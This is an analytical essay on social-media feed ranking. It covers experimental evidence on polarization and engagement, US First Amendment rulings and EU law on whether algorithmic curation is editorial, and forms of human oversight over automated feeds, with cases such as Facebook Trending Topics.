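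The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and planned to pool the five rankers for the main test. Three outcomes showed statistically significant effects: affective polarization, users' experiences on the services, and active time. The table gives polarization and experience in standard deviations and time on X in minutes a day. An asterisk again marks results that are not significant at the 5% level.

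| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Positive experiences | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015* | −0.025* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016* | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy ideas about each party | −0.020* | −0.064 | +0.36 |
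| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011* | −0.010* | −0.51 |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19* |
| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.038 | +0.32 |

The effect on polarization is tiny. It would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party averaged about 40 degrees, and the new rankers narrowed it by 1.5 degrees. That change alone is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but the effect is significant for an index that also includes how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

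Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party and found an effect of 2.1 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as similar, but they measured the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap narrowed partly because participants seemed to cool towards their own party, although neither this cooling nor the warming towards the other party was significant by itself. Liking one's own party less reduces polarization on this measure, but it doesn't obviously make a society friendlier.

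The finding could also be due to chance, because the study tested ten outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the rankers had no effect, at least one would pass the 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. The finding is more credible because the estimates for all five rankers point the same way and the researchers chose the outcome and the pooled test beforehand. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the result was smaller and not significant when the analysis excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment.

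The rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These changes are small, but the increase on X was roughly a tenth, because participants averaged only about three minutes a day there in the browsers that the researchers could monitor. Evidently a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a service. However, Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, so the effect depends on the ranker and the service.

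Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and also the largest negative effect on users' experiences. It didn't improve participants' knowledge of the news. An experiment can estimate the size of both effects, but somebody who runs a feed would still have to decide whether slightly less hostility is worth a slightly worse experience.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

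The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed wanted the political tweets in the ranked timeline less than those in the chronological timeline. This counts against the usual defence of engagement-based ranking, that it gives people what they want, as shown by what they click, like and reply to.

The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the whole timeline, ranking increased hostility towards political opponents by 0.24 standard deviations, and users said the political tweets it selected made them feel worse about the other side. The researchers asked about these feelings immediately after each tweet, so their answers don't show a lasting change in attitude. People spent more time on Twitter with the ranked timeline, even though they disliked part of what it showed them.

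Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced anger and hostility, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The researchers also tried a ranking that, among tweets a user rated equally, put those without such hostility first. This reduced hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side. Ranking by stated preferences avoids some of the problems of ranking by engagement, but those preferences also reflect a wish to hear one's own side attack the other, and whoever designs the feed has to decide whether to satisfy that wish.

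*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In autumn 2024, 715 American X users reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values' order in those posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

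People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between a person's values and the values that the ranker amplified was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain the difference. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to were slightly opposed to their values on average. People often reply to argue, and X's ranker gives replies far more weight than likes. If a resident replies to a councillor's post to call him a liar, the ranker may show her more of his posts. When she argues with those too, the predicted chance that she'll reply to him rises again.

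Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The finding that the ranker amplified values at odds with users' own is better supported than this explanation for it. A company could test the explanation by giving replies less weight in the ranking for a random group of users and checking whether the mismatch shrinks.

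### How a ranking can feed on itself

In most of these experiments, participants' choices had little effect on what other people saw. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) let one person's choices change the next person's list. Their first experiment, in May and June 2025, had 432 American participants. Each saw ten articles about the same event, labelled by political leaning from left to right, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. People preferred articles near the top and articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those with the most extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

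For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,534 people and compared two ways of ordering the articles. In the neutral version, each click added one point to an article's popularity for everybody. In the other version, a click followed by a like or share added 101 points, and only people from the same political camp affected one another's lists.

Suppose ten readers on the left click on a moderate article and three like it, while eight click on a more extreme article and four like it. In the neutral version, the moderate article leads ten points to eight. In the version that rewards engagement, the extreme article leads 408 to 310, so the next left-leaning reader sees it higher up and is more likely to click on it.

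The real participants behaved similarly. Rewarding engagement within political camps raised clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side by about 20%, mostly drawing them away from centrist articles. The experiment measured which articles people read, not whether their opinions changed. It also tested rewarding likes and separating the camps together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from each. In simulations, separating the camps had the stronger effect on polarization.

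A bonus of 100 points is also extreme, and people answering questions for pay may not behave as they do on a social network. The experiment still shows a way for a small, active group to change what more moderate people read, even though the software has no rule about politics.

### Evidence from YouTube

Studies have found that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through links on other sites or through subscriptions, as Milli and colleagues note, although people often claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step towards extreme videos. In the title of a 2025 paper on YouTube recommendation experiments, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure. Stray and colleagues class these experiments as laboratory studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

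This is reasonable evidence against a strong and rapid effect on most viewers, but weaker evidence about slow effects. Recommendations could influence what viewers subscribe to, just as ranking influenced whom people followed in the X experiment. An experiment could test this by randomly choosing which new viewers receive recommendations and tracking their subscriptions for a year.

### Mood and wellbeing

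Ranking can change how people feel while they read. In the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness on a 100-point scale when asked in their feed. People who saw more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. Neither effect was significant in the survey at the end of the experiment.

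Experiments have found no effect on longer-term wellbeing. In the X experiment, seven weeks on a different feed did not significantly change life satisfaction. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a standard five-question wellbeing index and estimated an effect of −0.003 standard deviations, precisely enough to make an average effect larger than about 0.04 unlikely. The participants were American adults who kept using social media while researchers changed part of what they saw, so the results don't settle whether social media as a whole harms people, or whether a particular ranker harms teenagers or people who are already unwell.

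### Effects on public discourse

All the feed experiments on real services are limited because they changed what a few thousand people saw, while almost everyone who writes posts kept writing for the usual ranker. If X ranked hostile posts lower for all its users, politicians who had relied on them might write differently, and so might journalists. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make the benefits larger than the ones they measured. That is plausible, but writers might also find new ways to provoke people that the software doesn't recognise, and nobody has measured which would happen.

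The same problem affects comparisons with a chronological feed. If years of engagement-based ranking have led people to write angrier posts, the chronological feed contains those posts too, and the comparison will understate the effect of ranking. A company could estimate that effect better by changing the ranker for every user in some regions, leaving it alone in others, and comparing what people in each region write.

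Ranking may also affect people who never open the app. Laspra told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and political leaders use X heavily and carry what they find there into other media. If enough residents see the brown-water post, a local reporter may call the council, and the council may test the water for the whole town. If the ranker places the post too low for them to see, that may not happen. A survey of the post's readers would miss this difference, and none of these experiments can estimate it for a single post. But a newspaper editor would consider this kind of consequence when deciding whether to put the story on the front page.

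## When an automated choice is an editorial decision

Suppose the editor of the town's newspaper hears about the brown water. She sends a reporter, drops a story about a golf tournament to make room, and puts the water on the front page because she thinks residents should know about it before they use it again. An editorial decision is a choice like hers to select, exclude or give prominence to material, based on a view of what readers should see.

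Software can select content, exclude it and give it prominence, and X's ranker does all three. It's harder to find a view about what people should see behind those choices. Nobody at X thinks the town should see the post about the dog before the one about the water, although somebody set the ranker's weights and wrote the rules on spam.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to override an editor. If the automated ranking of a feed is an editorial decision, the same limit would apply to a law that required a human editor to do the ranking.

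### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. Texas banned them from doing so because of a post's viewpoint. Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of five, also explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

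Kagan started from a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because choosing what goes into a paper is the editor's job. The Court later applied the same reasoning to a power company's newsletter, a cable operator's choice of channels and the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade. But it ruled against a shopping mall that objected to admitting people handing out leaflets, and against law schools that objected to admitting military recruiters, because neither was expressing anything by letting them in. The First Amendment therefore applies only if the host is expressing something itself and the unwanted material would change that expression.

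Kagan grouped the two feeds with the newspaper. Facebook and YouTube have written standards describing what they disfavour, and they write algorithms to apply them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech. It didn't matter to the majority that the platforms accept nearly everything else, since the parade's organisers had also let in almost everyone. It also didn't matter that few people would mistake a user's post for Facebook's opinion. The majority did not require a person to have looked at each post.

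In a footnote, however, Kagan wrote that the Court was not deciding whether the First Amendment protects feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* concludes that the ruling covers moderation under community rules but not the choices that make up most of a feed. That probably reads too much into the footnote, which covers only feeds that respond "solely" to user behaviour. Kagan added that the platforms' standards do show up in their main feeds, so she did not treat those feeds as purely behavioural.

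### Justice Barrett's three algorithms

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and wrote her own, describing three kinds of algorithm. For each kind, one can ask which human choice explains what happened to a particular post.

In Barrett's first example, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate or take a certain position on a public-health issue, and they build an algorithm to find and delete those posts. She thought the First Amendment protects this choice even if no person sees the deletions. The reasoning is easy to follow when the software works correctly. If a service bans posts that recommend drinking bleach and the software deletes one, whoever wrote the ban had already decided that people should not see such a post.

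The argument is less convincing when the software makes a mistake. Whoever sets a classifier's threshold accepts that it will flag some innocent posts, but nobody thinks those posts should disappear. If the brown-water post is one of them, its removal is a side effect of an editorial decision about other posts.

Barrett then asked about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts she will like. What happens to the brown-water post then depends on the user's past behaviour, other people's behaviour, and the algorithm's objective and weights. The company chose the objective and the weights, but neither concerns water. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, complained that nobody was putting forward an algorithm like this. Two years later, a federal judge described three companies' feeds in much the same terms.

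Her last example was a platform whose owners tell an AI tool only to remove "hateful" content, leaving a large language model to determine what is hateful. The owners chose the word and the model, but whether the word covers a crude joke about the town's councillors depends on how the model was trained, perhaps by another company. If the owners gave two models the same instruction and only one removed the joke, the owners' view of what is hateful couldn't explain the difference, because it was the same both times.

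An editor who tells her deputy to keep hateful letters off the page also lets someone else decide what "hateful" means, but the deputy is a person who judges each letter and can defend that judgment to her. When a model removes a joke as hateful, it's possible that nobody ever thought the joke should go. Barrett said only that technology may weaken the connection between a removal and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. She did not say how a court should decide such a case.

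### What designers choose

The people who build these systems choose the objective and the training data, test the results and decide whether to release the system. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, argues that a site's judgement about what its users want is an opinion, and that publishers and shops have always tried to give customers what they want. Choosing content because it sells is still an editorial decision, as when a tabloid editor runs stories about celebrity divorces.

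This is a good answer to anyone who thinks no person chose anything. But the tabloid editor knows which divorce is on the page, while whoever set X's reply weight knew nothing about the brown-water post and may have had no opinion about any subject people post about. The weight reflects that person's view of what sort of feed X should be, perhaps one with more conversation. It makes sense to call setting it an editorial decision about the feed, but it's a stretch to call it one about the post.

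The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, argues that protection for machine decisions should depend on how closely they reflect human choices and evaluations (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*).

A company using an LLM can do a lot to bring the model's choices closer to its own. It could replace the word "hateful" in its instructions with ten pages of definitions and borderline examples, then have its staff judge 1,000 posts and compare their answers with the model's. If they disagree about 80 posts, the staff could rewrite the instructions and test them on another 1,000. If that test finds 20 disagreements, the company can fairly say that its own staff would have made most of the removals, but not about posts unlike any in the tests. There is no particular number of disagreements at which the model's choice becomes the company's,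 yet a court has to decide whether the First Amendment applies.

### California's law on feeds for minors

California tested this with SB 976, a 2024 law on "addictive feeds". Unless a parent consents, a service may not use information about a user or her device to select or order her feed if it knows she is a minor. The exceptions include posts from creators she has expressly asked to see, and she can still search. A sixteen-year-old in the town could therefore see the brown-water post if she asked for the woman's posts or searched for it, but not because software predicted that she would reply.

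NetChoice, one of the trade associations from the Supreme Court case, challenged the law first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, which NetChoice had not shown. He described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then brought separate cases with evidence about their own systems.

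On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while those cases continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies had argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting; their models predict it from each user's history, so the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests.

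The companies pointed out that their employees set the objective and monitor the systems. Davila answered that the companies have decided to show users whatever will interest them, without specifying what that content is. When people at a company write a moderation rule, such as a ban on nudity, they do specify the content. Davila also thought that moderation rules carry a moral judgement that personalisation lacks, since a company shows someone cat videos because they will interest that person, not because it thinks cats are good.

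Davila's argument about the blank is better than his comparison with a mirror. A company can reorder a reader's feed by changing the reply weight, even if her behaviour stays the same. Milli et al. and Epstein et al. found that a ranked feed can go against users' own preferences and values. The feed reflects whichever parts of a reader's behaviour the company has decided to count. This shows that the company made a choice, but not that anyone filled in the blank, so Davila's conclusion could be right even if the mirror is a poor description.

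The moral test is even weaker. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) asks why the Constitution should protect a judgement that content is bad but not a judgement that it will interest someone. Newspaper editors make few moral judgements when they choose crosswords and football stories, but those choices are still editorial.

Davila also needed to separate moderation, which SB 976 does not affect, from personalisation. He found that each company first applies its rules to the pool of possible posts and then ranks what remains. But moderation and personalisation are not always so distinct. He says moderation at the first stage can lower a post's priority as well as remove the post, and Meta has said it can use an LLM's analysis of an Instagram post for both ranking and policy enforcement.

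That makes it harder to describe Meta's ranking as "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content", Davila's phrase for the companies' systems. Still, software can detect that a post is angry and show it to readers who respond to anger without anyone at Meta having a view on whether angry posts deserve to be seen.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could show that the provisions are unconstitutional. He later refused a second request to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies took their case to the Ninth Circuit in September, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In October, MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported that the state had asked the appeals court to uphold the restrictions.

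Other judges have also relied on Kagan's footnote. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that one court cited it in refusing to dismiss the District of Columbia's case against Meta, and that a New York judge cited it in the state's case against TikTok.

### Feeds that mix rules and predictions

Most large feeds combine written standards with predictions about users. The Florida law from *Moody* went back to Judge Robert Hinkle of the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida, who wrote the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* in June 2026. Florida argued that algorithms choose content by users' viewing habits, without human involvement. Hinkle accepted that viewing habits might be the main factor, but he rejected the claim that people were uninvolved, because people write the standards, build algorithms that incorporate them and keep a great deal of content off the platforms.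 He noted that the Supreme Court had referred to editorial judgements "influencing" the feeds, not fully determining them. He concluded that the First Amendment applies to what he called mixed curation.

Hinkle thought automation matters after a court has decided that the First Amendment applies, when it asks whether the government has a good enough reason for its rule. A platform that mainly uses algorithms to keep people watching might have to accept regulation that a court would strike down elsewhere. Davila, by contrast, considered automation when deciding whether the First Amendment applied at all. Under his approach, California doesn't have to justify restricting a feed that isn't expressive, whereas under Hinkle's a state must justify the restriction, though it may succeed.

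The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because Florida's law makes platforms carry posts they would otherwise remove, while California's limits the use of information about a minor. Hinkle denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial, so he did not strike down the Florida law.

Hinkle's approach seems better suited to a feed such as X's, where an outsider can't easily separate the rules from the predictions. Asking whether the whole feed is expressive leads to an argument about which part matters most, so it's more useful to ask what a given law would change and whose view of what should be seen it would override. For example, a law that capped the reply weight would override somebody's view of how much replies should count, while one that made X carry spam would override a judgement about content.

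A law on ranking can also go wrong by treating every placement as interference. Florida's law forbids platforms to use "post-prioritization" on posts by or about political candidates, and defines the term to include placing a post ahead of or below others. Hinkle pointed out that a platform could comply only by shutting down, since every post in a list is above or below another. Florida's lawyers replied that the law really requires chronological order, a baseline the legislature had left out.

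Companies don't always benefit when courts treat their feeds as expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, an appeals court held that recommendations were TikTok's own speech and therefore fell outside Section 230, the US law that shields services from liability for users' posts.

### The audience's interest in the selection

Readers may have a right to receive a selection even if nobody who made it had formed a view about what they should see. Calvert stresses that the First Amendment gives minors significant protection of their own, and that SB 976 makes it harder for them to find lawful material they want. Meta, TikTok and Google made a similar argument, adding that search is a poor substitute when a service holds so much material.

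Davila answered that the law doesn't remove any content and that minors can still look for it. He contrasted the law with a federal rule that had led most cable operators to block sexually explicit channels for two-thirds of the day, when viewers couldn't get the programmes at all.

His answer works for a teenager who already knows what she wants, but less well for the brown-water post, because a girl whose own tap still runs clear has no reason to search for it. A feed helps her mainly by finding things she didn't know to ask for. Still, the argument for the audience is strongest when the feed supplies what people want, and the evidence on that is mixed. The argument also supports access to a good selection no matter who or what makes it, so it gives no reason to call the selection an editorial decision.

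### Editorial responsibility in European law

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers broadcasters, streaming services and video platforms, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of programmes and their organisation in a schedule or catalogue. The European Media Freedom Act, which has largely applied since August 2025, extends a similar definition to the press. Neither definition requires that the result express a message or that a person approve each item.

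The newspaper editor clearly has editorial responsibility, because she controls both what goes into the paper and where it goes. A streaming service that licenses 5,000 films and lets software arrange them for each viewer also has it, since the service chose the films. A video-sharing platform generally does not, because its users decide what to upload. The directive describes such a platform as one that organises videos, including by algorithm, but has no editorial responsibility for them.

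So European law can treat a company as having a great deal of control over prominence without treating it as an editor. The legal definition is meant to identify who is responsible for a programme under media law, and it would be a large step to make YouTube responsible as a broadcaster for every upload. The distinction still seems odd if one considers only the feed, because a ranker that shows a reader 35 posts out of thousands has selected them in any ordinary sense, and a post it never shows is effectively missing from the catalogue. The introductory notes to the Media Freedom Act allow for a company to be both a platform and an editor, where it exercises editorial control over a section of its service.

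Both laws also define an editorial decision as one taken regularly, in the day-to-day running of a media service, to exercise editorial responsibility. Choosing tomorrow's front page fits this definition, but setting a reply weight in August and leaving it unchanged until the next update doesn't fit it well, even though the weight affects far more readers.

The same feed can therefore count as editorial under the American test but not under the European one. Hinkle found enough human judgement in the platforms' feeds for the First Amendment to apply, while the directive would treat YouTube's arrangement of users' videos as organisation without editorial responsibility. These positions are compatible because an American court is deciding whether to protect a company from the state, while the directive assigns duties. But they do make a company's legal status as an editor in one place poor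 evidence of who made a decision.

### Article 50(4) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses editorial responsibility for another purpose. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced or altered it. There is an exemption if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime.)

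Suppose the town's newspaper has an LLM write a report on the latest water tests. If an editor checks the report and the paper takes responsibility for it, the paper doesn't have to label it. If the software publishes reports automatically, without review or editorial control, the paper has to label them, even though it is still responsible for them. A site where nobody held editorial responsibility would have to label such a report even if a volunteer had checked it carefully.

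The article covers the production of text, not its ranking, so it doesn't require X to disclose that software put the brown-water post in fortieth place. But a recommender agent may do both, selecting the day's local news and writing its own summary instead of listing links. The company running it would probably have to disclose that AI wrote the summary, unless it met both conditions for the exemption. The article wouldn't require the company to disclose that the agent had decided to leave the water out of the summary, though that might matter more to the reader.

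The exemption is also easier to claim than it may sound. The responsible party can be a company, so no named editor has to take responsibility for the text, and the article doesn't specify how thorough a review must be. An editor who spends twenty minutes comparing the water report with the laboratory's figures has reviewed it, but a publisher might also count it as review when an editor approves 200 reports an hour, spending 18 seconds on each.

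## Forms of human authority over automated choices

Human authority is effective only if the person has the information and time to use it. An editor who approves a report every 18 seconds can reject any report but has no time to judge it. People can exercise authority over a feed in five ways. The times in the table are approximate.

| Form | What the person must know | Time needed | What the person can change |
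|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each item | The item, its context and the standard for publishing it | Seconds to hours per item, before anyone sees it | Whether that item goes out |
| Reviewing exceptions | The same, plus why the software referred the item | Minutes per item, often while the post is spreading | Only the items the software refers |
| Setting rules and objectives | How a rule affects many kinds of posts | Days or weeks to test a change | Every later decision under the rule |
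| Monitoring with power to stop | What normal operation looks like, and what will run after a stop | Constant attention, then minutes to act | Whether a system or feature keeps running |
| Deciding appeals | The rule, the post, the reasons for the decision and the author's reply | Minutes to weeks, after the decision | The outcome for that post, and sometimes the rule |

Under item-level approval, a named person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as on a newspaper's front page. On a feed, the workload depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose the 20,000 users in the brown-water town write 2,000 posts a day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Two people could do the resulting 17 or so hours of work. But if each user opens the feed five times a day and gets 35 posts each time, the software places posts 3.5 million times a day. Approving every placement would take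 about 3,600 people working eight-hour days. A service could therefore require approval before it recommends a post to anyone, but not before it shows the post to each reader.

Having people review only the exceptions takes fewer reviewers than having them check every post, because software decides the easy cases. Suppose it removes posts that a classifier rates at least 90% likely to break a rule, leaves up those below 50%, and sends the rest to a reviewer. If a post that breaks no rule is rated 70%, the reviewer can keep it up. If it is rated 95%, it is removed and no reviewer sees it. The reviewer therefore can't correct mistakes where the classifier's rating is very high or very low, and whoever sets the two limits decides how much authority the reviewer has.

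People who set rules and objectives depend on test results to know what effects their choices have. A company that tries a new reply weight on 1% of users for two weeks will learn how it affects replies and time spent, but not how it affects local news unless someone decided to measure that. *Editorial responsibilities arising from personalization algorithms*, by Koene, Vallejos and colleagues, concludes that accountability lies mainly with the platform because users can neither see nor adjust the ranking criteria. Some users can now type requests, but they still don't set the weights.

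Someone who monitors a system watches totals rather than individual posts. If user reports triple an hour after a ranking change, an engineer can reverse the change in minutes, as long as she has an earlier version to restore and doesn't need a manager's permission. She can't use a stop button to move the brown-water post up, and she won't get an alarm about a slow effect, such as a change in whom people follow.

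Appeals usually come too late to restore a post's audience, and they are a better check on suppression than on amplification. Someone whose post is suppressed has a reason to appeal, if she finds out. When a service promotes a false post, the person who wrote it won't complain, and the people whose posts it displaced don't know they were affected.

### Meaningful human control

Someone can hold one of these positions and still control very little. The same problem came up in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet for people to have that control.

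Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. One can check this by asking what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. They give the example of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

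A moderation classifier trained on past hoaxes could go wrong in the same way. It may catch many hoaxes, but it will treat the brown-water post the same way whether or not the woman's water is brown. The company wants to remove hoaxes because they are false, but the software doesn't respond to that reason.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineers know that the classifier can't tell a true warning from a hoax, but they assume that the policy team answers for removals. The head of policy accepts that responsibility but thinks the classifier can tell the difference. None of them meets the condition, because it requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de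 Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

On this account, having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no real choice. Nor does a person have to approve each act. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a commander could in principle control a weapon by deciding where to use it, if she understood it well enough. They doubt that commanders currently do. By the same reasoning, someone who sets the rules for a feed could control it without reading any posts, as long as the software responds to the reasons behind the rules.

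The account is harder to apply to feeds because it doesn't specify whose reasons should count. A ranker might respond well to an executive's wish for longer visits and not at all to a reader's wish for reliable local news. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the two conditions can disagree about whether a system meets them, and that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Commanders can refer to the laws of war, but there is no settled view of what a feed is for.

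### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was nearest to it, even if that person had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. American news reports concentrated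 on the pilots' mistakes.

Elish agrees that the pilots made mistakes, but two of the three had mostly flown aircraft in which pilots watch more than they steer. The system also gave them control in an emergency, when people are least able to take over. She found a similar pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators had to infer the level of cooling water from a misleading reading, and early headlines blamed human error.

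Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Investigators had been working for months before the story became public, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident, when the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it. She studied only a handful of cases, so they can't show how often this happens.

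Content reviewers could easily end up in that position. Suppose a service shows a reviewer the text of the brown-water post but not the photograph or the other reports from the same street, and lets her only keep or remove the post. If she removes it and people fall ill, the company can truthfully say that a person made the decision.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

Facebook launched Trending Topics in 2014 as a list of news subjects, separate from its main feed. Facebook (2016) explained how it worked in a letter to John Thune, who chaired the US Senate's commerce committee. An algorithm detected subjects with sudden increases in posts and put them in a queue. Contractors from Accenture, a consulting firm, then approved each topic or set it aside, following guidelines set by Facebook's own employees, and wrote a short description of each approved topic. They set aside about half the topics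 at some point, mostly because no particular event lay behind them, as with #lunch, which rose every day around noon.

In May 2016, Gizmodo reported former workers' claims that Facebook's curators had routinely suppressed stories popular with conservatives. Facebook analysed more than 3,000 decisions and found almost identical approval rates for liberal and conservative topics. That doesn't rule out bias, because one group of topics may have deserved approval more often. Facebook was also investigating itself.

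However, Facebook also told Thune that until July 2015, curators could not accept a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. This rule could explain some of the complaints, because a curator with no political motive could have followed it and kept out a story that the large news organisations had ignored.

The curators could also make up for the algorithm's weaknesses. It looked for sudden increases, so it missed subjects that stayed popular for a long time. Curators added "Ferguson" for this reason after a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Koene and colleagues cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's observation that the early protests there hardly appeared in Facebook's main feed, which had no curators and was full of people taking the "ice bucket challenge".

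The public had little idea of how much the curators did. Facebook wrote in *Information About Trending Topics* (2016) that eligible topics were "surfaced by our algorithms, not people", though it acknowledged that a team checked their quality. Algorithms did fill the queue of eligible topics, but people decided which of them appeared in Trending. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Senator Thune expressed concern that describing the algorithm as objective could mislead users.

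On 26 August, Facebook announced that it was automating more of the process, and it dismissed the curators. Lichterman (2016) counted 26 of them, though other reports said there were between 15 and 18. That weekend, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton.

Facebook still had people in the process when the Kelly story got through. Its announcement, *Search FYI*, said that people would still confirm that each topic concerned a real event. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* described a new group of people whose job was to correct the algorithm's mistakes. Facebook later said that its editors had thought the Kelly story was legitimate, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016).

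The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can’t fix it* (2016) explained that, under the new guidelines, the reviewers had checked that posts about Kelly existed, not whether they were true. Facebook had also told Thune in May that it would stop letting reviewers set a topic aside because its source was unreliable, since this gave them more discretion than the company intended. So people still approved each item in August, but they had fewer grounds for rejecting one.

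Elish's idea fits the new reviewers better than the original curators. The curators had some discretion, so it was reasonable to ask how they had used it. They lost their jobs even though Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias. The new reviewers then took the blame for an error that their instructions had made likely.

### Authority without accountability

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. People can have a great deal of authority over a feed without owing this duty to the people it affects.

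In January 2023, the journalist Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could push a chosen video to a target number of views, which they called "heating". An internal document estimated that heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views, while TikTok told Forbes that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in its main feed. Both figures could be right, because a heated video gets far more views than most. Some employees broke the company's rules by heating their own accounts or those of people they knew, which brought one account more than three million views.

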